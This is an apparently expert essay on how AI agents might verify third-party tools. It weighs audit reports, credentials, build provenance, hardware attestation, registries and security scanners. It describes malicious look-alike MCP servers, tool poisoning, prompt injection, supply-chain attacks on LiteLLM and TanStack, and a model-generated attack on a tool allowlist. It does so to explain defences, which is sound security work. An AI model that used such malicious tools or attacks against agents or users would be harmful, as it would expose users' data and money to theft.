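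HIPAA is the American law on the privacy and security of health data. The US Department of Health and Human Services does not require companies to certify their compliance and, according to its guidance, does not recognise the certifications that private firms sell. A company with a certificate still has the same legal duties, and the department can still find it in violation. "HIPAA-Audit", one of the example types in both drafts, could therefore mean a thorough outside assessment or a logo from a website. Google presents the trust manifest as a means of "meeting enterprise compliance standards like HIPAA", but a catalog entry is not enough to meet them. A hospital that lets an outside company handle patient records needs a contract with that company, known as a business associate agreement, which an agent can't obtain by reading a manifest.

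The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to what a tool's users need, because it applies to products instead of organisations. Its main obligations are due to take effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to meet security requirements, deal with vulnerabilities, and sign a declaration that the product conforms. For most products, the manufacturer can assess conformity itself. Makers of some "important" products, such as password managers, can do so only if they fully apply recognised standards. Other important products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor.

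A declaration of conformity may therefore rest entirely on the manufacturer's own judgement. It has some value as evidence because a false declaration can lead to a fine, but it is different evidence from an independent assessment. ARD's type field would distinguish the two only if the publisher chose to label them differently. The Act also fits remote tools poorly. An MCP server that users install could count as a product, but a standalone online service would generally fall outside the Act, which covers online processing mainly where a product depends on it.

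### An audited company with an unaudited tool

Suppose Northfield's SOC 2 Type 2 report covers January to December 2025, and the firm launched its invoice reader in March 2026. The report is genuine and the auditor's opinion is favourable, but the report is about Northfield's older document archive. Neither draft forbids Northfield from attaching it to the invoice reader's entry.

Even a report that included the invoice reader would provide little evidence about what the tool returns. To test how Northfield controls changes to its software, an auditor might pick 25 changes from the year and check whether a second employee approved each one. Those approvals show that colleagues looked at the changes, but not that the reader extracts the correct bank account from a badly scanned invoice or deletes the file afterwards.

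A company can also leave its suppliers' controls out of its SOC 2 report. If Northfield sends each scan to another firm's language model, the report may name that firm but exclude its controls. The furniture company's invoices would then pass through a system that Northfield's auditor never examined.

The type label doesn't indicate the audit's outcome either. An auditor who finds serious failures gives a qualified or adverse opinion, but the document is still a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so a client that filters for the label would accept it.

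In Harrow's case, the auditor may have done everything right. The company had good controls during the audit period, and an intruder broke in afterwards. The report still has some value, because firms that review their logs and restrict access to their servers are more likely to prevent break-ins or notice them early. But the accounting agent can't use it to determine whether Harrow's server is compromised today.

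### When a badge makes a tool more suspect

A badge's value as evidence depends on how much more often honest publishers have it than dishonest ones. The odds rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, makes this exact:

```
posterior odds   = prior odds × likelihood ratio
likelihood ratio = P(badge | malicious) / P(badge | honest)
```

The prior odds are the odds that a listing is malicious before the client looks for a badge, and the posterior odds are the odds once it has found one. Suppose that 2% of the listings in a registry are malicious, and that a badge appears on 60% of the malicious listings and 30% of the honest ones:

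```
prior odds       = 0.02 / 0.98 = 1/49
likelihood ratio = 0.60 / 0.30 = 2
posterior odds   = 2/49
probability      = 2/51, or about 3.9%
```

In a registry of 10,000 listings, 120 malicious and 2,940 honest ones would have the badge. Only about 1.2% of the listings without it would be malicious. A client that preferred listings with badges would face more than three times the risk of one that avoided them.

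The percentages are invented, but the pattern is plausible wherever a badge is easy to get. A well-known company may not bother to get one, but a stranger who wants to steal invoices has a strong reason to. If the badge were hard to get dishonestly and appeared on only 3% of malicious listings, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1, and the chance that a listing with the badge is malicious would fall to about 0.2%.

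Benjamin Edelman found a real trust badge that was a reason for suspicion. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first circulated in 2006, he compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals, with other sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated tests looked for problems such as harmful downloads and spam after registration.

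| | Untrustworthy sites | Other sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 50 | 874 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 501,237 | 2.6% |

These counts give a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, close to the one in the invented example. Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe did too little to check whether applicants deserved trust, so the seal attracted sites that needed to look more trustworthy than they were.

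The comparison isn't entirely fair to TRUSTe. Its seal concerned privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor also tested for other things. Sites with seals also tended to be commercial ones, which had more opportunity to misbehave, but the difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. This suggests that certification need not attract the wrong applicants if the checks are stricter.

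TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, so no court ruled on the allegations. The missed rechecks probably don't explain Edelman's result, since his data come from the start of that period. A separate weakness is that outsiders had no easy way to tell a seal TRUSTe had just reviewed from one it had neglected for years. ARD's attestation object has the same weakness because it has no field for the date of the last check.

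### LiteLLM and Delve

In March 2026, an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used open-source Python package, drew attention to the certificates its developers held. The package lets a program call many companies' language models in the same way. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions that collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from users' machines. A researcher at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack after an MCP plugin in his code editor installed LiteLLM as a dependency. PyPI blocked the package within hours.

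LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification at the time. TechCrunch reported that the company had obtained both through Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. Days before the attack, an anonymous writer had accused Delve of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they complied with security and privacy rules. The writer alleged that Delve supplied fabricated evidence and relied on auditors who approved reports without proper examination.

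Delve called the accusations misleading. It said that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It also said that the evidence the writer described as fabricated was a set of templates like those its competitors offer. TechCrunch's reports from that month present the accusations as allegations and cite no finding by a court or regulator. At the end of March, LiteLLM said it would stop using Delve and repeat its certification with another provider and an independent auditor.

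This case doesn't show that better certificates would have prevented the attack. LiteLLM said it believed the attackers got in through a compromised security scanner used in its build process, which a rigorous auditor could easily have missed. The allegations against Delve are also separate from how LiteLLM lost control of its package. Still, a client that checked LiteLLM's certification on the day of the attack would have found the same claims as the day before, and those claims would have looked the same whether or not the accusations against Delve were true.

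### Credentials signed by the issuer

A better attestation would come from the auditor directly, in a form that software can read. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which also standardised DIDs, has a format for this called Verifiable Credentials. An issuer makes claims about a subject and signs them, the subject keeps the credential and presents it, and a verifier checks it. Suppose Northfield's auditor is a fictional firm called Calder. Its credential might look like this, without the signature and the lines that identify the vocabulary:

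```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "SecurityAuditCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:web:calder.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-03-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:web:northfield.example",
    "system": "urn:air:northfield.example:finance:invoice-reader",
    "report": "SOC 2 Type 2",
    "period": "2025-01-01/2025-12-31",
    "opinion": "unqualified"
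  },
  "credentialStatus": {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "4127",
    "statusListCredential": "https://calder.example/status/3"
  }
}
```

The client verifies the signature with Calder's public key instead of Northfield's. It confirms that the credential's subject is the publisher it found and that its system is the tool it wants to call. It then looks up position 4127 in Calder's status list, a string of ones and zeros in which a one means Calder has revoked the credential. The list covers many credentials, so Calder can't tell from a download which company the client is checking.

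Such a credential would prevent several tricks that work with a PDF. The owner of northfield-invoices.example could copy it, but it names northfield.example as its subject. Northfield couldn't reuse it for a newer tool, because it also names a specific system. Publishers could start using these credentials now, since the address in an ARD attestation can point to one.

However, W3C's standard requires an issuer and a subject but not an expiry date or a status list, and each issuer defines the details of scope. A client that needs any of these has to reject credentials without them. At present that would exclude almost everyone, because auditors normally deliver their reports as documents for people to read. API Evangelist described no credential of this kind in any of the nine catalogs, including that of Roboflow, which has a SOC 2 attestation.

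Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose credentials for individual tools and skills. In their design, a Global Agent Registry signs an identity card for every agent, and the card sets the most that the agent may ever do. When an agent asks for access to a tool, the tool's provider checks the card and issues a credential to that particular agent. The credential contains the tool's address, a hash of its interface and the permissions it needs. Anyone who later finds the agent makes four checks before dealing with it:

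- The provider's signature is valid, as is the registry's endorsement if there is one.
- The credential names this agent and no other.
- The permissions the tool needs are within the limit on the agent's card.
- The credential has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.

Suppose the furniture company hands its invoices to an outside bookkeeping agent that claims to use Northfield's reader. The credential would prove that Northfield gave this agent access, and another agent couldn't use the credential. An agent whose card doesn't allow payments also couldn't advertise a tool that needs to make payments. Both protections improve on a self-written list of capabilities.

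The credential would reveal much less about whether the reader is safe. Northfield signs the credential for its own tool, and the look-alike could do the same. The registry's endorsement might provide a second opinion, but it is optional. The hash covers the tool's interface and not its code, so Harrow's credential would have stayed valid after the intruder changed the server. Zou and colleagues' checks establish that an agent has authorisation, not that it will do the job well or honestly, although they claim that an agent "cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess".

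They also assume that the Global Agent Registry is honest and that nobody has stolen its main key. The design doesn't address an agent that misuses its legitimate permissions after a prompt injection. The paper defers benchmarks and detailed proofs to later publications, so there is no evidence yet of how the system would perform.

A client can verify that Calder signed the credential, but not that its staff examined the invoice reader carefully. If Calder approved every applicant, its credentials would be as easy to verify as a strict auditor's. Revocation has a similar limit, because an auditor can withdraw a credential only after learning of a problem, and nobody had noticed the break-in at Harrow.

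Someone therefore has to decide which issuers to accept. The accounting and certification industries use methods such as licences and accreditation, but these did not prevent the dispute over Delve. Publishers also usually pay for their own audits, which gives auditors some reason to be lenient. A registry could choose and pay the auditor instead, but it would probably pass the cost on to publishers as a listing fee.

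### Where attestations help

Attestations are most useful when a person has time to read them. Before the furniture company lets its agents use Northfield's invoice reader, its purchasing department can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for the full SOC 2 report. The department can then check whether the report covers the reader, which controls failed, and which suppliers the auditor left out. It can also ask Northfield what has changed since the audit period ended.

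The client can then enforce that decision automatically. It stores the report's hash and the date by which someone should review it again. If Northfield replaces the report or the date passes, the client stops the calls until a person has reviewed the report. The hash is useful here because the company has read the file it identifies.

Attestations also help a company meet its own duties. Invoices can contain personal data, such as a self-employed carpenter's name and bank account. Under the GDPR, a company that passes such data to a service provider must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees and sign a contract with it. An audit report can support that choice. The trust manifest can also link to a privacy policy and terms of service, which at least show the reviewer what Northfield promises about storing and sharing files.

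If those promises are false, a customer or a regulator has grounds to act. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in official privacy programmes. The risk of such a case deters firms with assets and a reputation to lose. It has little effect on an anonymous publisher who can disappear after a week, and a settlement years later won't recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

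A SOC 2 audit can cost tens of thousands of dollars, which Alice can't spend on a free weather tool. A registry that required an audit from every publisher would lose her and many others like her. A client can reasonably do without an audit when a tool receives only the name of a city.

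## What build provenance and hardware attestation prove

Build provenance and hardware attestation are about the code itself, whereas an audit report describes how a company worked during some past period. Provenance links a software file to the source code and build that produced it, and hardware attestation gives a client evidence of which code a remote server has loaded. Both can be accurate even if the code is malicious and, for example, steals invoices.

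### From source code to a signed statement

Suppose Northfield also offers its invoice reader as an npm package that customers run on their own machines. The source code is public on GitHub, but customers install a finished package, and someone could add code to it that isn't in the public source. To let customers check for this, Northfield builds the package on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's build scripts, called workflows, on temporary machines.

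1. GitHub gives the running workflow an OIDC token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository and workflow it belongs to. (OIDC, or OpenID Connect, is a standard for proving identity online.)
2. The workflow creates a new key pair and sends the token and the public key to Sigstore, a free public service for signing software. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to Northfield's workflow. The certificate expires within minutes, so Northfield has no long-term signing key to lose.
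3. The workflow signs a statement that contains the package's hash, the source commit (one exact saved version of the code) and the name of the build service.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a transparency log, which works much like the log in Agent Name Service.
5. The client downloads the package and makes these checks:

```
accept the package only if
  hash(package) = the hash in the signed statement
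  the signature is valid under a Sigstore certificate
  the transparency log contains the entry
  the repository and workflow = the ones the client expects
```

PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the download page of a Python package, shows a build provenance record. It lists the file's hash, a commit in the repository agentrust-io/trace-spec, the workflow publish.yml, GitHub as the token's issuer, and Sigstore log entry 1803839626. It also lists the repository's access as "private", so an outsider could learn which commit the file came from but may not have been able to read that commit when the package came out.

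The last check is the difficult one for an agent that has just found a tool. If the furniture company already uses Northfield's package, its client can store the name of the right repository. Otherwise the client must take the name from the catalog or the package page, and the publisher writes both. The owner of northfield-invoices.example can build a package from their own repository, and it will pass all of these checks. The log is again more useful to Northfield, which can watch it for signatures that its own workflow should not have made.

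### The TanStack packages

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how well a build resists tampering.

| Level | What the build must do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Produce provenance | Anyone can forge it |
| Build L2 | Run on a hosted service that signs the provenance | Hostile code inside the build can alter the package or use the build's identity |
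| Build L3 | Keep builds apart from each other and signing keys out of their reach | The source code or a dependency may be malicious |

An attack on 11 May 2026 showed why the difference between L2 and L3 matters. Attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, and all the files had valid provenance. SLSA (2026), the framework's own analysis, traces the attack in three steps.

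One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests (proposed changes) with the main repository's privileges. The attacker opened a pull request containing malicious code, which planted altered files in a cache of downloaded packages that several workflows shared. When TanStack's release workflow loaded the cache, the planted code read the OIDC token from the machine's memory and published packages directly to npm.

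The provenance accurately named the expected repository, workflow and build service, so a client that required TanStack's usual builder would have accepted the packages. The build was not properly isolated, so an outsider's code could reach the release workflow and use its identity.

Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported that the packages had valid Level 3 (L3) provenance. The SLSA project disputes this because npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, and L3 forbids both the shared cache and access to signing secrets. SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, but its reading of the requirements seems sound. A client that accepts only L3 therefore needs to know which level the build service meets, rather than rely on a label.

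The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. It also reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, but an investigation by the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in code that Grafana delivers to end users. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), the security company Socket dates the wider campaign to 29 April and suspects a group called TeamPCP.

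The one visible anomaly was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test caught a problem after the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish them. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run succeeded, but SLSA estimates that an alert on packages from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

An independent rebuild would also have helped. The malicious code was in TanStack's cache, not its source, so building the same commit on a clean machine would have produced a different package. SLSA also describes summary attestations, in which a trusted verifier checks all the evidence and signs one result. That would suit an agent that has only seconds to decide, although the client has to choose which verifier to trust.

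None of this would have stopped postmark-mcp. Its publisher himself added the line that copied emails, so an L3 build would have produced accurate provenance for the malicious version. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether a second person reviewed a change, but a dishonest publisher can have an accomplice approve it or approve it from another account.

### The catalog checks a different file

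The provenance data in *AI Catalog* includes an optional hash that a client compares with the document at an entry's address. In the June 2026 text, the field is named sourceDigest.

The hash covers only the file at the address, so the protection depends on what that file contains. In the draft's example of a skill, the file is skill.zip, which holds the instructions and scripts that the agent will use. In the example of an MCP server, the file is server-card.json, which only describes the server, so the hash would still have matched after Harrow's intruder changed the server's code.

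The field name "sourceDigest" is also misleading. The client hashes the file at the address, so a publisher who took the name literally and gave the hash of the source code would fail the check even if the tool were legitimate. An entry may also contain its document inline instead of linking to it, which leaves the client with nothing to fetch.

The draft's procedure for checking provenance ends with this comparison. It doesn't have the client verify a build service's signature or look for a log entry. Northfield could list a signed SLSA statement among its attestations, but a client would need its own rules to use it.

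For a package that runs on the customer's machine, the client can follow the card to npm and check the provenance there. With a remote server, the client still can't tell whether the running build is the one the provenance describes.

### Measuring code on a running server

Hardware attestation is meant to close that gap. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) points out that whoever controls an ordinary machine can read a program's memory and change what the program does. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), designed to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. Intel SGX protects a single program this way, while AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect a whole virtual machine.

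If Northfield ran its reader in a TEE, the accounting agent's client could check it before sending an invoice:

1. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a hash of the code and data loaded into it. This hash is the measurement.
2. The client sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce, with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
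4. A verifier, which may be the client or a service it trusts, checks the signature and compares the measurement with an expected value.
5. If everything matches, the client sends the invoice over a connection that only the measured code can decrypt.

```
report = sign(chip key, measurement, nonce, hash(server's public key))

accept only if
  the chip maker vouches for the chip key
  nonce       = the one the client just sent
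  public key  = the one in use on this connection
  measurement = the expected value
```

The nonce prevents replay (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). Without it, Harrow's intruder could save a report from before the break-in and keep presenting it. An impostor could also forward the client's nonce to Northfield's genuine server, pass the answer back, and receive the invoice if there were no public key.

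*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) describes a prototype that binds its reports this way, by hashing the nonce together with public keys. But the prototype accepts each machine's signing key without checking that a real security chip holds it, so a program could imitate the chip. The prototype therefore demonstrates the message exchange but not the protection it is meant to provide.

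A client may also have to repeat the check. The MCP release of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol, and any request can now go to any copy of a server. A report from one machine is not evidence about the machine that handles the next invoice, unless the client ties each new connection to its own report.

### What the measurement misses

On AMD SEV-SNP, the measurement covers the virtual machine's initial state. If an intruder replaced Harrow's program and restarted the server, the measurement would change, and a client that knew the old value would refuse to connect. But the measurement would stay the same if an intruder exploited a bug in the running program to change the bank account in its answers.

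Settings are a less obvious problem. Northfield's reader might start up, then download a file that lists where to store finished scans. If the measurement doesn't include that file, anyone who can edit it can send copies of the invoices elsewhere while every report stays valid. Intel TDX lets running software update four of its five measurement registers, so developers can record such files as they load. But developers have to choose to do this, and the verifier has to know what to expect in each register.

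The measurement also covers only the protected area. If the reader sends each scan to another firm's language model, the report does not cover that firm's servers. The scan could leak there, or the model could return the wrong account number and the attested program would pass that number on unchanged.

The hardware also has flaws. Siddique cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX systems with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign a report for any measurement. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which limits the risk from remote hackers. But when an agent finds a tool on the open web, the tool's unknown publisher may own the machine. A client could accept reports only from servers in a known cloud provider's data centre, though it would then be trusting the provider's physical security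 as well as the chip.

### Who sets the expected value

A measurement is a string of letters and digits, and someone has to tell the verifier which string is correct. *TrustMee* (2026) describes the roles in RATS, the IETF's standard model for remote attestation. It treats the server as the attester and includes "reference value providers" among the parties that give the verifier its trusted input. RATS does not specify who should provide the reference values for a given tool, and how much a match proves depends largely on who does.

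| Who supplies the expected value | What a match shows |
|---|---|
| The publisher | The server loaded the program that the publisher named |
| The client, from its first connection | The server loaded the same program as last time |
| Someone who rebuilt the published source | The server loaded a program built from that source |
| Someone who also reviewed the source | The server loaded a program that a reviewer has examined |

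The check in the first row protects Northfield's customers from a dishonest cloud operator, but not from Northfield itself. The look-alike could run its invoice-copying program in a TEE, publish the program's correct measurement, and pass this check. Even the check in the last row depends on how good the reviewer is.

The third and fourth rows require a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same file. Otherwise an honest rebuild has a different hash, and nobody can tell it from a tampered one. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, checked 115 TEE applications for reproducibility. Most came from a public list of open-source SGX projects, and the rest from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. They tried to rebuild the 27 that provided both source code and a reference measurement, and counted the other 88 as not reproducible.

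| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| In the study | 115 |
| Provided both source code and a reference to compare with | 27 |
| Compiled without the developers' help | 25 |
| Matched the reference using public information | 7 |
| Matched only with extra information from the developers | 3 |

Of the 115, 105 (91%) could not be reproduced. Most failed because outsiders had no source code or nothing to compare a rebuild with. Others failed for ordinary reasons, such as a build that writes the current time into the file. Some programs contained secrets that outsiders could not include in a rebuild.

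The sample probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is for well-run services, because it leans heavily towards SGX and counts a project as active if it had a single change since January 2020. But only one of the 12 SGX developers the researchers interviewed described reproducibility as a priority, even though SGX's main promise is that outsiders can check the code.

Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people could rebuild the software and publish the measurements, so that other users don't have to rebuild it themselves. A registry could do the same for the tools it lists, and a client could then take milliseconds to compare the measurement in a server's report with the one the registry published. Someone would have to repeat the work for every release.

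### Metere's admission protocol

A tool server can be called "attested" without any hardware attestation. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) proposes an MCP extension that relies on a signed document rather than a processor to attest the server. Metere works at Enclawed, whose agent software already includes the extension. He wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without giving the model a tool that could delete every message.

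Under the proposal, a server posts a small file at a fixed address on its domain. The file names the server and its publisher, and gives a clearance, the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. The client has a locked list of keys, called the trust root, and each key may vouch only for certain levels. Before it admits the server, the client confirms that:

- the document is for an MCP server and has a signature;
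- the signing key is in the trust root, has not expired, and may vouch for this level;
- the signature is valid;
- the server's level is at least as high as the data requires;
- the server's domain is on the document's list of permitted domains, if there is one.

In the default scheme, internal data has rank 1 and confidential data has rank 2. If the furniture company marks its invoices confidential, the client refuses a server cleared only for internal data. The client also keeps a list of permitted tools for each admitted server and blocks any other call before it reaches the network. In strict mode, the client refuses servers that fail a check, while in permissive mode it only warns. In both modes, it records every decision in a log that reveals later edits.

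Metere reports that all 48 tests of the software passed. In the largest trial, a language model generated 27,025 tool names meant to get past the list of permitted tools, along with 14,378 forged documents, and the client rejected every one. Because the client accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key, these attacks could have succeeded only if the code was faulty. The trial therefore shows that the code works as intended, but not that an admitted server will act safely. A smaller set of handwritten and generated attacks was more informative because it revealed that an earlier version did not check which domain had served the document.

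The list of permitted domains fixes that weakness, but it is optional. If Northfield left it out, the owner of northfield-invoices.example could post an exact copy of Northfield's document and pass, unless the client checked the connection some other way. Harrow's document would also have stayed valid after the break-in, because it contains no measurement of the server's code. Metere leaves expiry dates for individual documents and a way to revoke keys to future work, and changes after admission to separate monitoring software.

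Under the specification, clients are supposed to ignore unknown fields in the document, but the formal schema rejects any document that has them. The specification also lets a server deliver the document during MCP's opening handshake, but the July release removed that handshake. Servers can still deliver the document through the fixed web address.

A bigger obstacle for runtime discovery is that someone has to fill the trust root and the tool lists in advance. Google publishes no such document for its Gmail server, so Enclawed uses a bridge that it signed itself and skips the check. A reader that the accounting agent had just found would have neither a bridge nor a place on the list, so the strict mode would refuse it. Refusing it is safe, but it limits the agent to tools that a person approved beforehand.

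In 2026, Mas, Vilaplana and colleagues proposed a related blueprint for an MCP registry in the journal *Future Internet*, covering cryptographic provenance and runtime integrity. Chen and colleagues group it with Metere's protocol among the defences that act when a tool is admitted, in contrast to their own method, which compares a tool's responses over time.

### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) uses protected hardware to produce evidence about the agent's side of a call. OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of the specification. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI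 Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition.

A TRACE record is a signed file that describes what an agent ran and under which rules. This is part of the example for version 0.1 on PyPI, with the hashes shortened:

```json
"runtime": { "platform": "amd-sev-snp", "measurement": "sha384:c9e4..." },
"policy": { "bundle_hash": "sha256:b2c3...", "enforcement_mode": "enforce" },
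"tool_transcript": { "hash": "sha256:d4e5...", "call_count": 3 },
"build_provenance": { "slsa_level": 2, "digest": "sha256:e5f6..." },
"appraisal": { "status": "affirming",
               "verifier": "https://trust-authority.example.org" }
```

The record contains both kinds of evidence, a measurement of the running environment and a hash from the build. It also names the verifier that judged them, so a reader who accepts an "affirming" result is relying on that verifier's expected values. It includes only a hash and a count of the tool calls, so an auditor would also need the transcript to see what the agent sent.

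The main software that produces these records is cMCP, a gateway between the agent and its tools. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains that it runs inside a TEE and checks each call against a written policy. The hardware report includes the policy's hash, so an outsider can confirm which rules were in force. The gateway issues one record per session by default, but operators can configure it to issue one per call. It can also run without special hardware, but then its records carry no hardware attestation.

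TRACE is at an early stage. Its developers have tested their verifier on genuine reports from an AMD machine in Microsoft's cloud and an Intel machine in Google's. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads don't measure whether the records help anyone detect a problem.

The records also stop at the gateway, and extending attestation to the tool's own server is planned for a later phase. For now, the furniture company could use TRACE to show a supplier that its agent sent an invoice only to Harrow's reader, under a policy that allowed the call. The transcript would also include the call in which Harrow's server returned the intruder's bank account, and would correctly record that call as permitted.

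## Registry review, security scanners and reputation

A registry can examine a tool before listing it and monitor it afterwards, so it has time for checks that a client can't do in a few seconds, such as questioning a publisher's auditor or rebuilding the publisher's software. ARD leaves this work to whoever runs the registry, and operators differ greatly in how much of it they do.

### Four kinds of registry

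The least demanding kind of registry is an open index, a public list that anyone can add to, with links to code hosted elsewhere. Li and Gao found that 6.75% of the links on one such index, mcp.so, led to no valid server files. They also counted 209 entries that a stranger could hijack, 111 through the maintainer's account and 98 through a redirected link. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from MCP marketplaces over 14 days and found only 8,401 valid projects among them.

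Registries also seem to rarely review entries for security before listing them. The security company OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 registries, and nine accepted it without a security review, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

The official MCP Registry checks accounts and domains and limits the length and format of text fields. According to its documentation, it leaves scanning server code to others. In 2025, Socket quoted Antanavicius, one of the people behind the registry, as saying that code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would have to wait until after the first version.

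Under the MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy*, the registry's maintainers manually remove malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up servers that are buggy, have security vulnerabilities or do the same thing as others. The look-alike invoice reader would be hard to remove under these rules because it works. Northfield could complain about the copied name, but to get the server removed as malware, Northfield would need to show that it keeps copies of invoices, which nobody can see from outside the server.

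When the maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted" and normally leave the rest of the entry readable. Clients and other registries can detect the removal by requesting all entries changed since a given date. A client that has saved the server's address and never checks for changes will keep calling the server.

GitHub's agent finder can search a curated catalog, where a stranger can't list a tool just by posting a file on a website. How much a listing proves depends on the operator's criteria and on whether anyone reviews the tool again after an update. The operator can immediately remove an entry from future searches, but this doesn't disconnect a tool that a client has already stored.

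A company's private registry can be the strictest of the four because the company also controls the clients. Narajala and colleagues proposed a registry of this kind, run by administrators. According to *MCPGuard* (2025), it limits which agents may use which server, gives each server a trust score that can change, and monitors for unusual events. If the company's clients check the registry before each call, a removal takes effect immediately.

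| Registry | Typical check before listing | Who can remove an entry | How a client learns of the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open index | Little or none | The index's operator | Usually only by searching again |
| Official MCP Registry | Control of the account or domain, and the entry's format | The maintainers | By asking for the entry's current status |
| Curated public catalog | Whatever the operator's criteria require | The operator | By searching again, unless the operator sends a notice |
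| Private registry | Whatever the company requires | The company's administrators | At the next call, if the client checks each time |

### When one registry relies on another

Suppose the furniture company has a private registry of 40 tools that its staff have reviewed, and none of the tools reads invoices. If the registry uses federation, it passes the accounting agent's query to a public registry that checks only domains. The private registry, which the company trusts, then returns the look-alike to the agent with a score of 96, even though no employee has examined it.

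Each result names its source registry, so the client can tell the look-alike from the 40 reviewed tools, but this only helps if the client applies a different rule to outside results. A client that accepts whatever its private registry returns is in effect relying on the public registry's review. For invoices, the company could turn federation off or have the client hold outside results until an employee has checked them.

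MCP has a similar arrangement. Services called aggregators copy entries from the official registry and can add their own ratings and security checks. Aggregators that offer the same search interface as the registry are called subregistries. PolicyLayer, a company that sells risk records on 32,000 MCP servers, says it contacts live remote servers every hour and rescans any whose tools have changed. These checks should have caught the April edit to Harrow's description, but not the May change to its code.

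An aggregator can also import a listing and miss its removal. The MCP Registry's *Registry Aggregators* page recommends that aggregators keep each server's status up to date, but doesn't require it. Even if everyone complies, the delays add up. If an aggregator copies the official registry once a day, a private registry copies the aggregator once a week, and a client stores results for a day, the client could keep using a deleted server for up to nine days.

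Many servers appear in more than one directory. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 129,059 entries from eight public sources and found 56,053 distinct servers after merging forks, mirrors and close copies. When one directory removes a malicious server, the same code may therefore still be available elsewhere.

### Scanners that flag almost everything

Registries with thousands of entries can't have a person read all the code, so they use security scanners, which look for signs of danger in a tool's description, code or behaviour. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, July 2026) used an enlarged MCPZoo to test how reliable these scanners are.

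Most entries in MCP directories are source code that someone has to install and configure. For the December 2025 version of the dataset, Wu and colleagues had an AI agent work out what each project needed and build a container, a package with everything a program needs to run. If the build failed, the agent read the error messages and tried again. The researchers then confirmed that 16,356 servers started and returned a list of their tools.

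The July version uses several agents that also diagnose and repair faults when a server runs. It contains 113,927 servers, of which 64,611 are unique and more than 37,288 ran well enough to test. The total is lower than in December but the unique count is higher, so the collection method probably changed somewhat in between.

Existing scanners reported 96.89% of the servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a manually checked sample were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results for the same servers. "Risky" is broader than "malicious", since an honest developer can easily write a server with a security flaw. Most MCP servers may have some flaw, but alerts that are wrong more than half the time are poor evidence of it.

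They are even worse evidence of malice. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 servers are malicious, and that the scanners flag every one of them:

```
malicious and flagged          100
honest and flagged           9,589
all flagged servers          9,689
P(malicious | flagged) = 100 / 9,689 = 1.03%
```

Before the scan, the chance that a given server was malicious was 1%. A flag raises it to 1.03% at most, since any malicious server that the scanners missed would lower the figure. The likelihood ratio in the odds rule for trust badges is therefore about 1.03, so a client learns almost nothing from a flag. It would learn more from a clean result, since all 311 unflagged servers in this example are honest, but a client that accepted only unflagged servers would lose 97% of the available tools.

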